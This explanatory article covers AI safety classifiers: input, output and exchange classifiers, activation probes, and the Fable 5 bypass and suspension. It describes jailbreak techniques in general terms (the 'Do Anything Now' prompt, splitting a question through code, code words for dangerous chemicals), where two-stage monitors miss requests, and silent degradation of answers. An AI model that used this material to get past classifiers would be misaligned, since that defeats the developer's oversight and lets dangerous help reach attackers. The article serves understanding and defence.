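# Safety classifiers on deployed AI models: how they are bypassed, and why a narrow bypass can lead to a suspension

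## What a safety classifier does and what counts as a bypass

A safety classifier is an AI system that checks what goes into and comes out of another AI system, and blocks what the developer considers dangerous, such as help with writing a computer virus or making a chemical weapon. The other system is usually a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants. The classifier is normally much smaller and only decides whether a request, reply or whole exchange may go ahead.

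Classifiers are one of several safeguards, the measures a developer uses to limit misuse of a publicly available model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also uses access controls, trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, and monitors conversations afterwards. None of these works every time. People who want the forbidden output look for a bypass, more often called a jailbreak, which is a way to get the model to do what its safeguards should have blocked.

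### The path of a request

A bookshop might run a chatbot that is allowed to discuss any crime novel but must not give away the ending. When a customer types a question, an input classifier reads it before the main model answers. The classifier blocks "Who is the murderer?" but passes a request for a reading-group guide to the last chapter, because that looks innocent. The main model starts writing the guide, and an output classifier reads it as it appears, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. After each token, the output classifier estimates how likely the finished reply is to break the rule. If the estimate rises above a set threshold, the system cuts the reply off. Otherwise, the customer gets the whole guide, with no sign that it was checked.

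*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described this arrangement for Claude, with weapons information in place of plot endings. Checking token by token lets the user see text immediately instead of waiting for the full reply to be checked. It also requires the software around the classifier to work. During testing, a software error let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply, which made one tester's report look at first like a general defeat of the system.

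Checking the request and the reply separately can miss content that is recognisable only when the two are read together. Suppose the customer tells the chatbot to write "blue" for the butler and "green" for the widow, and then asks for a colour. If the chatbot replies "blue", a classifier that reads only replies cannot detect that this refers to the butler. Sharma and colleagues trained their input classifier to catch requests that set up such a code. The later design in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) addresses the problem more directly, with a classifier that judges each reply together with the conversation around it.

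Claude Fable 5, the Anthropic model at the centre of the events of June 2026, uses a two-stage check for cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report released with the model, an activation probe screens all traffic. A probe is a small classifier that takes little compute and reads the main model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while it works, instead of its text. Whatever the probe flags as suspicious goes to a second classifier, itself a trained language model, and the two results together determine whether to block it. The second classifier, which takes more compute, therefore runs on only a small part of the traffic. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has also used tiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* quotes OpenAI's description of a fast first classifier that only determines whether the content concerns biology.

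When a request to Fable 5 is blocked in Anthropic's apps, the system can fall back to another model instead of refusing. It sends the request to the newest model in the company's weaker Opus line, which was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch, and tells the user about the switch. Developers who use Fable 5 through its standard API get a block by default, along with the category of reason for it, and must set up the fallback themselves.

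Since June 2026, Anthropic has also had Claude assess the safety of each conversation right after responding. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Fable 5 this method caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones. The true catch rate could be higher or lower, because the method was measured against another classifier's judgments. The assessment comes too late to stop the reply, but it ranks conversations for human reviewers to look at.

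### Why refusal training is not enough

Developers add safety classifiers to models already trained to refuse dangerous requests because refusal training alone has a poor record. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recounts that early chatbots were trivial to jailbreak. The best-known trick, "Do Anything Now", was a block of text that a user could add to almost any forbidden question to make ChatGPT answer it.

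With a classifier added, the same attack has to get past several systems at once. A prompt that gets the main model to comply may be odd enough for the input classifier to flag, and the output classifier checks what the model actually wrote, however well the request was disguised. In automated tests on chemical weapons, using attacks held out of the classifiers' training, Sharma and colleagues found that the guarded system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, against 14% without classifiers. Anthropic ran these tests itself, on early 2025 technology and in a single subject, so the 95% figure is weak evidence of how well a classifier would work against cyberattacks today. The size of the gap is still a good reason to use one. The classifiers increased computation by about 24% and refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

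A separate classifier is also easier to change. Sharma and colleagues start from a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden topics, use a language model to write thousands of examples of each, and train the classifier on those examples. When a new danger turns up, they can amend the list and retrain the classifier without changing the main model.

### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8

Because classifiers sit outside the main model, a developer can offer one model with different sets of them. Anthropic did this on 9 June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both have the same weights, the numbers learned in training that determine a neural network's behaviour. Fable 5 is for general use and has additional safeguards. Mythos 5 has some of them removed, and at launch it was available only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations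 that defend critical software.

Fable 5's new classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (the large-scale harvesting of a model's answers to train a competing model). The System Card adds a fourth subject, work that would speed up frontier AI development. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reports that over 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions the model's performance was effectively the same as that of Mythos 5.

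In the remaining sessions the user gets Opus 4.8, which is much weaker at hacking. One of Anthropic's tests gave models a set of Firefox crashes and asked for a working exploit, meaning code that turns a software flaw into control over the program. Mythos 5, with its safeguards off, produced one in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic justified releasing Fable 5 by arguing that its classifiers fire so consistently on such tasks that it offers an attacker no more than Opus 4.8 would. In another exploit-writing test, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, though on average only after 27 turns of work. That test measured the model's ability and did not simulate a determined person trying to get past the classifiers.

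A successful bypass of Fable 5's safety classifiers can give the user access to Mythos 5, a capable model, for whatever requests the bypass covers.

Anthropic has since changed the launch settings. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026, while still barring areas such as virology and toxicology. Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, kept the classifiers and a wide safety margin in cybersecurity, but Anthropic says it blocks fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 did at launch.

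### False positives and missed detections

A classifier can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless request that it blocks, as when the bookshop's customer asks how to spell the detective's name and is refused. A missed detection is a harmful request that it lets through, as when the customer asks for the last chapter "in the style of a weather report" and learns who did it. Lowering the threshold for a block reduces missed detections but adds false positives, and raising it does the reverse. A better classifier can reduce both, but with any given classifier the developer has to accept more of one error to get less of the other.

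Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block some requests that it knew were probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. It calls this band of requests a safety margin, and a request for help debugging an ordinary program might fall within it. The launch figure of under 5% of sessions counts every session in which the classifiers triggered, rightly or wrongly, so it is not a false-positive rate. It is also an average over all users, and a security engineer or a biologist will have met far more blocks than someone planning a holiday.

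Much of the difficulty comes from dual use, meaning that the same help can serve defence or attack, research or harm. In the bookshop, a student writing an essay on plot twists and a prankster who wants to spoil the book for a friend may ask exactly the same question. Anthropic's example from cybersecurity is scanning a program for flaws, which a defender does to repair them and an attacker does before breaking in. The difference lies in who is asking and with whose permission. A classifier that reads only the conversation has little evidence of either beyond what the user chooses to say, and no amount of training on text fully solves that problem.

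### Uplift

Whether a missed detection does any damage depends on uplift, which is how much more an attacker can do with the model than with other available tools. If the bookshop's chatbot gives away the ending of a famous novel from the 1930s, there is no uplift, because any encyclopedia has it. The same classifier failure would provide uplift if the novel were coming out next month, because the ending would be hard to find elsewhere.

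"Uplift" is used in two senses. In its launch announcement, Anthropic defined it as help towards serious harm that the attacker could not have got from other sources, such as search engines. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on real cases of abuse, instead compares the harm done with AI to the harm done without it. If five rival chatbots can perform a task equally well, a sixth that performs it adds nothing compared with the other five, but possibly a great deal compared with having no AI. The first sense is the useful one for judging a bypass of a particular model, since blocking that model would only send the attacker to another. Its drawback is that each new model of similar ability makes every other developer's lapses look smaller.

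### Narrow and universal bypasses

A bypass is a method that a person can use again or pass on, whereas a missed detection can be an accident. To succeed, a bypass has to get past both the classifiers and the main model's own training to refuse. Anthropic does not count techniques that make Claude reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation begins, because the company publishes those instructions anyway.

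A narrow bypass works for one or a few specific behaviours. The bookshop's customer might discover that the chatbot will write a crossword clue whose answer is the murderer's name, but only for one novel. A universal bypass works across a wide range of forbidden requests with little or no adaptation. For example, the customer might find a paragraph that they can paste above any question to get the ending of any book in the shop. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it defined a jailbreak as universal if it gives the user, in effect, an unguarded model, whether through a single prompt, a script, or a harness (software that operates the model automatically). It contrasted this with lesser jailbreaks that work only in very limited settings or need fresh effort for each new situation.

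Other definitions of a universal jailbreak differ. Sharma and colleagues require it to reliably produce detailed, specific answers to the vast majority of questions within one subject. Under the System Card's definition, it must unblock most or all cybersecurity tasks at once. CNAS allows for a technique that also works in unrelated subjects, as "Do Anything Now" did. A method that unblocked all hacking tasks and no biology tasks would clearly be universal under the System Card's definition, but whether it would be under the launch wording is debatable. A claim that nobody has found a universal jailbreak therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition it uses.

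Sharma and colleagues give a good reason to worry most about universal bypasses. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a person without training needs correct, detailed help at nearly all of them and cannot tell when an answer is wrong. A narrow bypass gets such a person past one step. The argument is weaker for someone who already has the skills and needs help with only one step, and weaker still when one output could do serious harm by itself.

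How widely a bypass works and how much harm it allows are separate questions, but the word "minor" can refer to either. Anthropic's launch announcement used it for jailbreaks of limited reach. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) used it mainly for jailbreaks that get answers to requests inside the safety margin, which the classifiers had blocked only as a precaution. The later sense is more helpful. A narrow bypass may be minor in that sense, such as one that gets an ordinary debugging question answered, or it may unlock one thing that is dangerous.

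Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after releasing it, after reports of a bypass and then a US government order. The company called the bypass narrow, but US officials treated it as a national security matter, and its severity was still disputed two weeks later.

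## Deciding what to block and how cautiously

How much a bypass matters depends on what the developer was trying to block. The bypass behind the June 2026 suspension got Fable 5 to find flaws in software, which Anthropic wants the model to do in some cases but not in others. To judge how serious the bypass was, readers need to know which uses Anthropic wanted to prevent and how much acceptable use it also set the classifiers to block as a precaution.

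### From a written policy to a boundary

A classifier starts from a plain-language list of what to block and allow, which Anthropic calls a constitution. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one full revision. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the biology rules and spelled out harmless uses in detail. They asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, wrote new training data from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier. Then they checked that it still generally triggered on harmful requests and dual-use research.

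The trained classifier goes by what it learned from the examples and doesn't consult the rules themselves. So it may block a harmless request because the rules cover it, because it learned the rules badly, or because the developer set the threshold low. The user can't tell which, but the remedies differ. A nurse who asked Fable 5 to explain a blood test in June 2026 probably got an answer from Opus 4.8, because the policy at the time covered nearly all of biology, and only a change of policy could help. A programmer who also got an answer from Opus 4.8, but to an ordinary debugging question, had asked for something the policy allows.

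### The four categories of cyber use

After Fable 5 returned to service on 1 July 2026, Anthropic published its cyber policy in detail. The policy has four categories of use, from the most clearly dangerous to the most clearly harmless.

| Category | Two examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware; sabotaging a power or water system | Block everything |
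| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; writing exploits | Block, until Anthropic can better control who has access |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging; installing security patches | Allow; any block is probably a false positive |

An activity falls in the prohibited category when it is far more useful to attackers than to defenders. Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that a criminal can demand payment, is a clear case. Hiding from antivirus software and copying data out of a network are less clear, because professional defenders regularly practise both, as Anthropic acknowledges. Anthropic prohibits them anyway because they can do so much harm and appear so often in real attacks.

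High-risk dual use covers the daily work of people whose job is to imitate attackers, such as penetration testers, who break into a client's network with permission to find its weak points. An attacker would take the same steps, and a classifier can't verify that the client gave permission, so Anthropic blocks the whole category for general users. It presents this block as temporary, and lifting it would depend on a better way to identify trustworthy users rather than a better reading of their requests.

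Low-risk activities tend to be defensive, and Anthropic says it isn't highly concerned about them. It still blocks many of them because some high-risk requests look very similar. Benign activities improve an organisation's security and are almost impossible to abuse.

Some prohibited uses closely resemble benign ones. For example, taking malware apart to learn how it works is benign, but debugging it is prohibited. An analyst and a criminal might paste in the same code, so the classifier has to go by what each asks the model to do with it.

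The policy for the cyber classifiers also leaves out cheating in games, automated CAPTCHA solving, theft from cryptocurrency wallets, and scams that involve no malware. Separate classifiers block some of these, and Anthropic does not consider others harmful. Someone who got Fable 5 to help with a game cheat would therefore not have bypassed the cyber safeguards.

### Why only some vulnerability finding is off limits

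Finding vulnerabilities, the flaws an attacker could use to break into a program, falls into two of the categories. Looking for a flaw is low-risk dual use if other widely available models or tools can already find it. If they can't, Anthropic calls the search "high-uplift" and wants Fable 5's classifiers to block it.

Blocking all searches for software flaws would hinder defenders, who have to find a flaw before they can fix it. Security researchers and the US government have long held that responsible disclosure helps defenders more than attackers. But attackers do sometimes benefit, since they can build an exploit from a public report or a patch. Anthropic therefore blocks automatic exploit writing and searches for the very complex flaws that normally only top experts can find. If many models can find a flaw, though, blocking Fable 5 from finding it mostly keeps defenders from fixing it.

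This rule follows from the idea of uplift, but it is hard to enforce. A request to check a file for security flaws might turn up a beginner's mistake or a flaw that experts have missed for ten years, and nobody knows which until the search is over. Nothing in the conversation shows whether a rival model could have found the same flaw, and the answer can change whenever another developer releases a model.

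Anthropic changed the rule in September 2026 with Fable 5.1, which lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, the form programmers write, but not in compiled binaries, the form computers run. Anthropic reasons that searching binaries is more often an offensive technique, since attackers often lack the source code, though it grants that some people have innocent reasons to do it. The new rule is easier for a classifier to apply because the form of the program is visible in the conversation. The drawback is that the rule no longer depends on uplift, so it permits searches for source-code flaws that no other model could find. Much important software is open source, so attackers can read that code too.

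### The safety margin

Even with a good policy, the classifier is unsure about many requests, so Anthropic uses a safety margin that makes it also block requests well short of violating the policy. The bookshop's policy only forbids the chatbot from naming the murderer, but a wide margin would also stop it from discussing the butler's debts.

Anthropic says the margin overlaps considerably with low-risk dual use, which makes false positives hard to count. If the classifier blocks a student from scanning a public website for a class, it has done what Anthropic set it to do, but to the student the block is a false positive because the request was harmless.

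Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much wider margin than any earlier Claude model, in effect using it as a substitute for a better classifier. *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that Anthropic expected the extra blocks to frustrate users, and accepted them so that it could make the model's other abilities widely available. According to the System Card, Anthropic put robustness and coverage first in order to launch sooner, and left precision for later.

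The margin also gives some protection against bypasses, because someone who gets just past the boundary has found only a minor one. A side effect, relevant to what happened in June, is that blocking more harmless requests creates more ways to bypass the classifier without reaching anything dangerous. Someone who hears only that a researcher "bypassed the safeguards" can't tell whether the bypass was minor or serious.

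### Biology: block nearly everything, then narrow

Anthropic's earlier models had classifiers that blocked a small set of questions related to biological weapons. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions, including harmless ones.

Anthropic gave two reasons in the launch announcement. It was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with dangerous research, and its models had become better at real scientific work. In one of its tests, models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. Anthropic's strongest models beat specialised protein models, although it had not trained them for this task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

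An exercise in the System Card supports this. Anthropic paired six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, with experts in using language models, and asked each pair to plan how to protect rice from an engineered fungus. Two of the three non-specialist pairs beat all three specialist pairs. Each pair had 16 hours for work that graders thought would take 40 to 95 working days without AI. Six pairs is a tiny sample and the task was defensive, so this is weak evidence about weapons. But the main worry is that a model could stand in for scarce experts, and here it seems to have done so. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could not yet replace the experts needed to develop a new biological weapon, but found this much less clear than for earlier models.

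Harmless biology requests are also hard to separate from dangerous ones. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the germ they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic parts of snake venom. Cybersecurity requests are ambiguous in the same way, but Anthropic chose to sort those. It says it blocked biology more broadly because misuse could be catastrophic. Practicality probably mattered too, since security is part of ordinary programming and banning the whole subject would have made Fable 5 much less useful to many of its main users, whereas most people rarely need to ask about biology.

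The August 2026 revision let the model answer everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork, and help doctors and nurses with more of their clinical work. It cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, though requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model. If the 85% figure is right, about six in seven of the biology requests blocked at launch were ones Anthropic was willing to allow two months later. That share may be too high, because Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applies the same figure only to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Anthropic did not publish a comparable figure for how many harmful requests the narrower classifier misses.

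### Why most blocks fall on harmless users

Harmful sessions are rare, which greatly affects how often a block is correct. Suppose a model handles 1,000,000 sessions, of which 100 are harmful. These numbers and the error rates below are invented.

Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 sessions are harmful. A classifier that detects 99% of harmful sessions catches 99 and misses 1. If it also blocks 0.5% of the 999,900 harmless sessions, that adds about 5,000 blocks. Only about 2% of all blocks are then correct (99 / (99 + 5,000)). The other 98% affect people who were doing nothing wrong, even though the classifier is right about 99.5% of all sessions.

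Now suppose that the developer widens the safety margin, so that detection rises to 99.9% and false positives rise to 5%.

| Setting | Harmful sessions missed | Harmless sessions blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% detection, 0.5% false positives | 1 | About 5,000 | About 2% |
| 99.9% detection, 5% false positives | 0.1 | About 50,000 | About 0.2% |

A miss of 0.1 means that the classifier misses one harmful session in every ten million sessions of all kinds. The wider margin catches 0.9 more harmful sessions per million but also blocks about 45,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 50,000 for each extra harmful session caught. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm the missed session would do. It looks absurd if the harm is a defaced website but easy to defend if the harm is an epidemic, so it can make sense to use a much wider margin in biology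 than in cybersecurity.

The calculation treats harmful sessions as independent, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had a separate 1% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. At 0.1% per attempt, that chance would be about 10%. These figures are only a rough guide, because real attempts resemble one another and a long run of blocks may draw attention to an account. They suggest that a wide margin helps more against a persistent attacker than the table implies.

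The same reasoning applies to the launch figure of under 5% of sessions interrupted. Anthropic did not report how many of those sessions were harmful. Suppose the classifiers interrupted 4% of sessions, and one session in every thousand was harmful, ten times the rate in the example. Even if the classifiers caught every harmful session, only one in 40 interrupted sessions would have been harmful.

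### Refusing, falling back or limiting silently

Because so many blocks fall on harmless users, what happens after a block matters a great deal. A refusal leaves the user with nothing, while a fallback gives them an answer from a weaker model, so they lose only the difference between that answer and Fable 5's. Anthropic called this a far better experience than an outright refusal. An attacker also gets an answer, but only the one the weaker model would have given anyway. Fallback therefore reduces the harm a wide margin does to harmless users without giving up much safety.

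The substitute model must be safe enough for the blocked subject. Fable 5.1 sends biology requests to the newer Claude Opus 5, but still sends cyber requests to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic's results on the Firefox exploit test suggest why. Opus 5 succeeded in 52.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8.

If there is no fallback, a single block can ruin a long task. When Anthropic ran OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well models operate a computer, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 scored zero on every task in which the safeguards intervened.

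Anthropic also tried a third option for requests that would help to build frontier AI models. At launch, Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened help with these requests without telling the user, rather than refusing or falling back. According to the original description, quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, the methods included changing the user's prompt and steering the model's internal activations. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison believed that the company had never before announced silent interventions of this kind.

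Many AI researchers objected to the silent limits. Fortune (2026) reported criticism from open-source developers and from safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access in an underhand way. By 11 June, two days after launch, Anthropic had replaced the silent limits with a fallback to an Opus model.

One argument for intervening silently is that a visible block shows an attacker where the boundary lies. Luta Security, the firm of the security researcher Katie Moussouris, says that whether or not Fable 5 shows a denial probably leaks information. But a user who doesn't know that an answer is worse than it should be may rely on it. That user also can't report a false positive, and a developer that launches with a wide margin and plans to narrow it later needs those reports.

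### Complaints about overblocking

Security professionals complain that the classifiers get in the way of the people Anthropic most wants to help. Luta Security, writing after the June repair had made the cyber classifier stricter, argues that routine coding and debugging is the daily work of defence, so a classifier that interrupts it slows defenders down. it-daily's *False Positives* collects developers' reports from the same period, including one that Fable 5 would not look for unused lines of code without switching to Opus. Programmers in C, C++ and Rust seemed to have the most trouble, and words such as "hook" and "unsafe", an ordinary keyword in Rust, could set off a block. These anecdotes can't show how common the problem was, but Anthropic's policy lists debugging as benign, so many of these blocks were mistakes by its own standard.

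Luta Security also mocked the biology classifier because a question about bee flatulence had apparently triggered it. Anthropic acknowledged a more basic problem, writing that even after the August revision, Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

In reply, Anthropic told Fortune that "users may experience more false positives as we refine these classifiers", and that it was working to reduce them as fast as possible. It also argues that without a broad biology block, it would have had to hold the whole model back for weeks or months. That is a fair answer for everyone outside biology. Biologists were hardly better off in their work than if Anthropic had delayed the release, though they were no worse off.

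Anthropic expected users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to see about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5. Part of that drop comes from the decision to allow searches for vulnerabilities in source code, so the figure does not measure how much better the classifier has become at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. Requests for penetration testing, exploit writing and searches of compiled binaries still go to an Opus model.

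Anthropic runs programmes to vet professionals who need the blocked abilities. Its Cyber Verification Program gives vetted defenders access to some Opus and Sonnet models with looser cyber safeguards. In September 2026, the company planned to add Mythos models soon, and a similar programme for life scientists, developed with the US government, had enrolled its first participants. Mythos 5.1 was then available only to a set of organisations in the United States, so a hospital security team in Kenya, for example, had to use weaker models for this work.

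## Building the classifier system

To enforce a written policy, a classifier has to check every conversation without a noticeable delay and at a cost the developer can sustain. Anthropic's current design comes from two research systems, which it published in January 2025 and January 2026. The older system stopped most attacks, but it was expensive to run, and attackers learned to exploit the way it judged requests and replies separately.

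### Training examples from written rules

Sharma and colleagues built the 2025 system, Constitutional Classifiers, from a constitution with a restricted list and a permitted list. For chemical weapons, the restricted list included acquiring, purifying and scaling up production of restricted chemicals. The permitted list included common medicines, household chemicals and high-school chemistry. The researchers considered the permitted list essential for avoiding needless refusals, presumably because a classifier trained only on examples of forbidden chemistry may block all chemistry.

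Language models then wrote the training examples. A model without refusal training produced requests on every topic in both lists, along with harmful and harmless replies, and another model removed any refusals. The researchers translated and paraphrased these examples and put them inside known jailbreaks, sometimes several at once. One request for purification instructions could appear in plain English, in French, and in French inside a jailbreak. They also gave a model descriptions of jailbreaking techniques and told it to invent new attacks, including very long and multi-turn ones. To limit false positives, they added harmless material from outside contractors rather than from Claude's users.

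With this method, a developer can train a classifier against a type of misuse before anyone has attempted it. But the examples are limited to what the researchers and their models came up with, and artificial requests may not resemble those of real users. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the 2026 paper, lists training data closer to real traffic as a possible improvement.

### Scoring an unfinished reply

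The input classifier was an existing language model that Sharma and colleagues trained further to label requests as harmful or harmless. The output classifier had a harder task, because it had to judge a reply before it was complete. In simplified form, its training minimised this quantity:

total error = λ × (error in predicting the next token) + sum over every position t of error(y, pₜ)

y is 1 if the finished reply is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and pₜ is the classifier's estimate of y after t tokens. The error at each token is small when the estimate is close to y and very large when it is confidently wrong. The next-token term, scaled by the constant λ, keeps training the classifier to model ordinary text.

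Because the classifier predicts how the reply will end, it can act before the forbidden part appears. Suppose the bookshop's chatbot begins, "In the last chapter, the inspector gathers the guests and reveals that the killer was". The estimated probability that the reply will give away the ending might be 0.05 after "chapter", 0.3 after "guests" and 0.8 after "killer was". With a threshold of 0.6, the system stops the reply before the killer's name appears.

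The system can't unblock a reply if the next sentence turns out to be harmless. Sharma and colleagues therefore also considered training on the highest estimate so far instead of the latest one, so that a single false alarm early in a harmless reply counts as an error for the rest of that reply. They found that this improved performance.

In the chemical weapons test described earlier, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. They also required nearly a quarter more computation and caused about one extra refusal in every 260 requests. In 2025, the researchers presented these drawbacks as small enough for practical use, but a year later *Constitutional Classifiers++* described them as having limited the system's viability.

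### Judging the request and the reply together

Further testing exposed the weakness of using separate input and output classifiers. Some attackers scattered parts of a forbidden question through long computer code, so that the input classifier detected only code. Others used code words, like the bookshop customer's "blue" and "green", and told the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings".

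The 2026 redesign replaced both with one exchange classifier. It first checks the request alone, then checks the reply in batches of tokens as the model writes it, using the whole conversation as context. The system stores the computation for text the classifier has already read, so it doesn't have to repeat it for each batch. The researchers took the kind of classifier they had trained on requests and showed it the replies as well, which required no new training method.

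In human red-teaming, the exchange classifier had fewer than half as many serious failures per attempt as the previous pair of classifiers. It also cost 50% more to run, because the old output classifier was a smaller model. The company already found the older system expensive, so most of the remaining work went into making the check cheaper.

### Reading the model's activations

The largest saving came from activation probes. The activations they read are long lists of numbers, one list for each token at each stage, or layer, of the main model's processing. The model has to compute them anyway to write its reply. A linear probe, the simplest kind, takes the activations a, multiplies each by a learned weight, and turns the total into a probability:

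p(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

The classifier consists only of the weights w and the constant b, both learned from labelled exchanges, and σ, a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

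Research from 2025 had already suggested that simple probes could work. Anthropic's alignment researchers found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie et al.) found that probes performed comparably to medium-sized language models used as monitors, with roughly a millionth of the computation. Both groups proposed using probes as a first filter, followed by a method that takes more computation.

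Training a probe for live use is difficult because the probe has to score every token, while the labels describe whole exchanges. If two conversations open with the same harmless paragraph about laboratory safety, and only one goes on to ask for something dangerous, ordinary training would push the probe to rate the shared paragraph as 50% likely to be harmful.

To deal with this, Anthropic's researchers averaged the probe's raw scores over 16 neighbouring tokens, so that one odd word could not set off an alarm. They also weighted each position in training by the exponential of its averaged score. A position with a score of 3 then counts about 148 times as much as one with a score of −2 (e⁵ ≈ 148), so the harmless opening of a harmful conversation has almost no influence. A high score in a harmless conversation is penalised heavily, which is appropriate because one alarm can cut off a reply.

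The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges that people had written to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small language model, but it was more likely to flag harmless scientific requests. That would be a serious fault in a classifier that blocked exchanges by itself.

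Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool, because an attacker who can shape what the model writes has much less control over its activations. We can't tell from the 7,000 exchanges whether this is true, since the people who wrote them were not trying to fool that probe. There is stronger evidence that a probe and a separate classifier make different mistakes. On the jailbreak attempts, their scores agreed less closely than the scores of two separate classifiers did, and averaging the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's gave better results than either alone. The researchers chose the averaging weights on the same exchanges they used to measure the result, so the measured gain is probably slightly too high.

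### What two stages save

A cheap classifier that is too quick to raise an alarm can still be useful if an alarm only triggers a closer look. Suppose that a probe costs 1% as much as running the main model and screens everything. It escalates 5% of traffic to a larger classifier that costs 30% as much as the main model. These numbers are invented, and the average cost is:

1% + (5% × 30%) = 1% + 1.5% = 2.5%

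Running the larger classifier on everything would cost 30%, twelve times as much. The saving depends on how much traffic the probe escalates.

| Share of traffic escalated | Added cost |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 4% |
| 40% | 13% |
| 100% | 31% |

A developer that wants a closer look at nearly every question in some popular subject therefore loses much of the benefit.

Anthropic's first two-stage system used a small language model to screen every exchange and escalate about 10% to a larger classifier. The small model used about a third as much compute per exchange as the larger classifier, but it accounted for about 77% of the system's total compute because it ran on all of them. Replacing it with a probe removes nearly all of that compute. In the final version, which Anthropic tried on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a probe screens every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier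 built from Haiku 4.5.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares the four designs, taking the cost of the separate input and output classifiers as 100%.

| Design | Relative computing cost | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small language model, then larger classifier | 27.8% | 0.036% |
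| Probe, then larger classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Anthropic reports that the final design uses roughly 1% as much computation as the main model. The saving came partly from the two stages and partly from newer models and more efficient software. In the version without a probe, the updated larger classifier would have cut computation to a third even if it had read everything.

Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. But when the researchers reran the older design for this comparison with a new threshold, it refused only 0.073% of traffic. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from retraining and better settings rather than the new architecture. The final design refused slightly more than the two before it. The strongest case for the redesign is that it uses far less compute and was harder to break in red-teaming.

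The 0.050% figure comes from a month-long shadow deployment, in which the classifiers scored real traffic without affecting what users saw. The probe flagged 5.5% of exchanges as suspicious and escalated them, so the 0.050% figure implies that the system cleared about 99% of those.

### What two stages miss

The same arrangement can let more harmful requests through. Suppose the probe and the larger classifier each catch 90% of harmful requests, their errors are independent, and the system blocks a request only if both flag it. Of 1,000 harmful requests, the probe escalates 900, and the larger classifier flags 810 of those. The system therefore misses 190 harmful requests, while either classifier alone would miss 100.

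The same rule also reduces the number of harmless requests the system blocks. If the probe escalates 5% of harmless requests, and the larger classifier confirms 1% of those, the system blocks only 0.05% of all harmless requests.

The usual remedy for the missed requests is to lower the probe's threshold for escalation. If it escalates 99% of harmful requests instead of 90%, the larger classifier receives 990 and confirms 891, and the misses fall from 190 to 109. The probe will also escalate more harmless traffic. If the escalated share of all traffic doubles from 5% to 10%, the overhead in the earlier example rises from 2.5% to 4%, a small increase for 81 fewer misses. Anthropic's researchers used this approach in the version without a probe, setting the small model's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks from internal red-teaming.

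Real mistakes are not independent. A heavily disguised request may get past both classifiers. If both missed the same 100 requests, adding the probe would cause no extra misses, because the larger classifier would have missed those requests anyway.

The system on Sonnet 4.5 also doesn't require strict agreement. For an escalated exchange, it combines the raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

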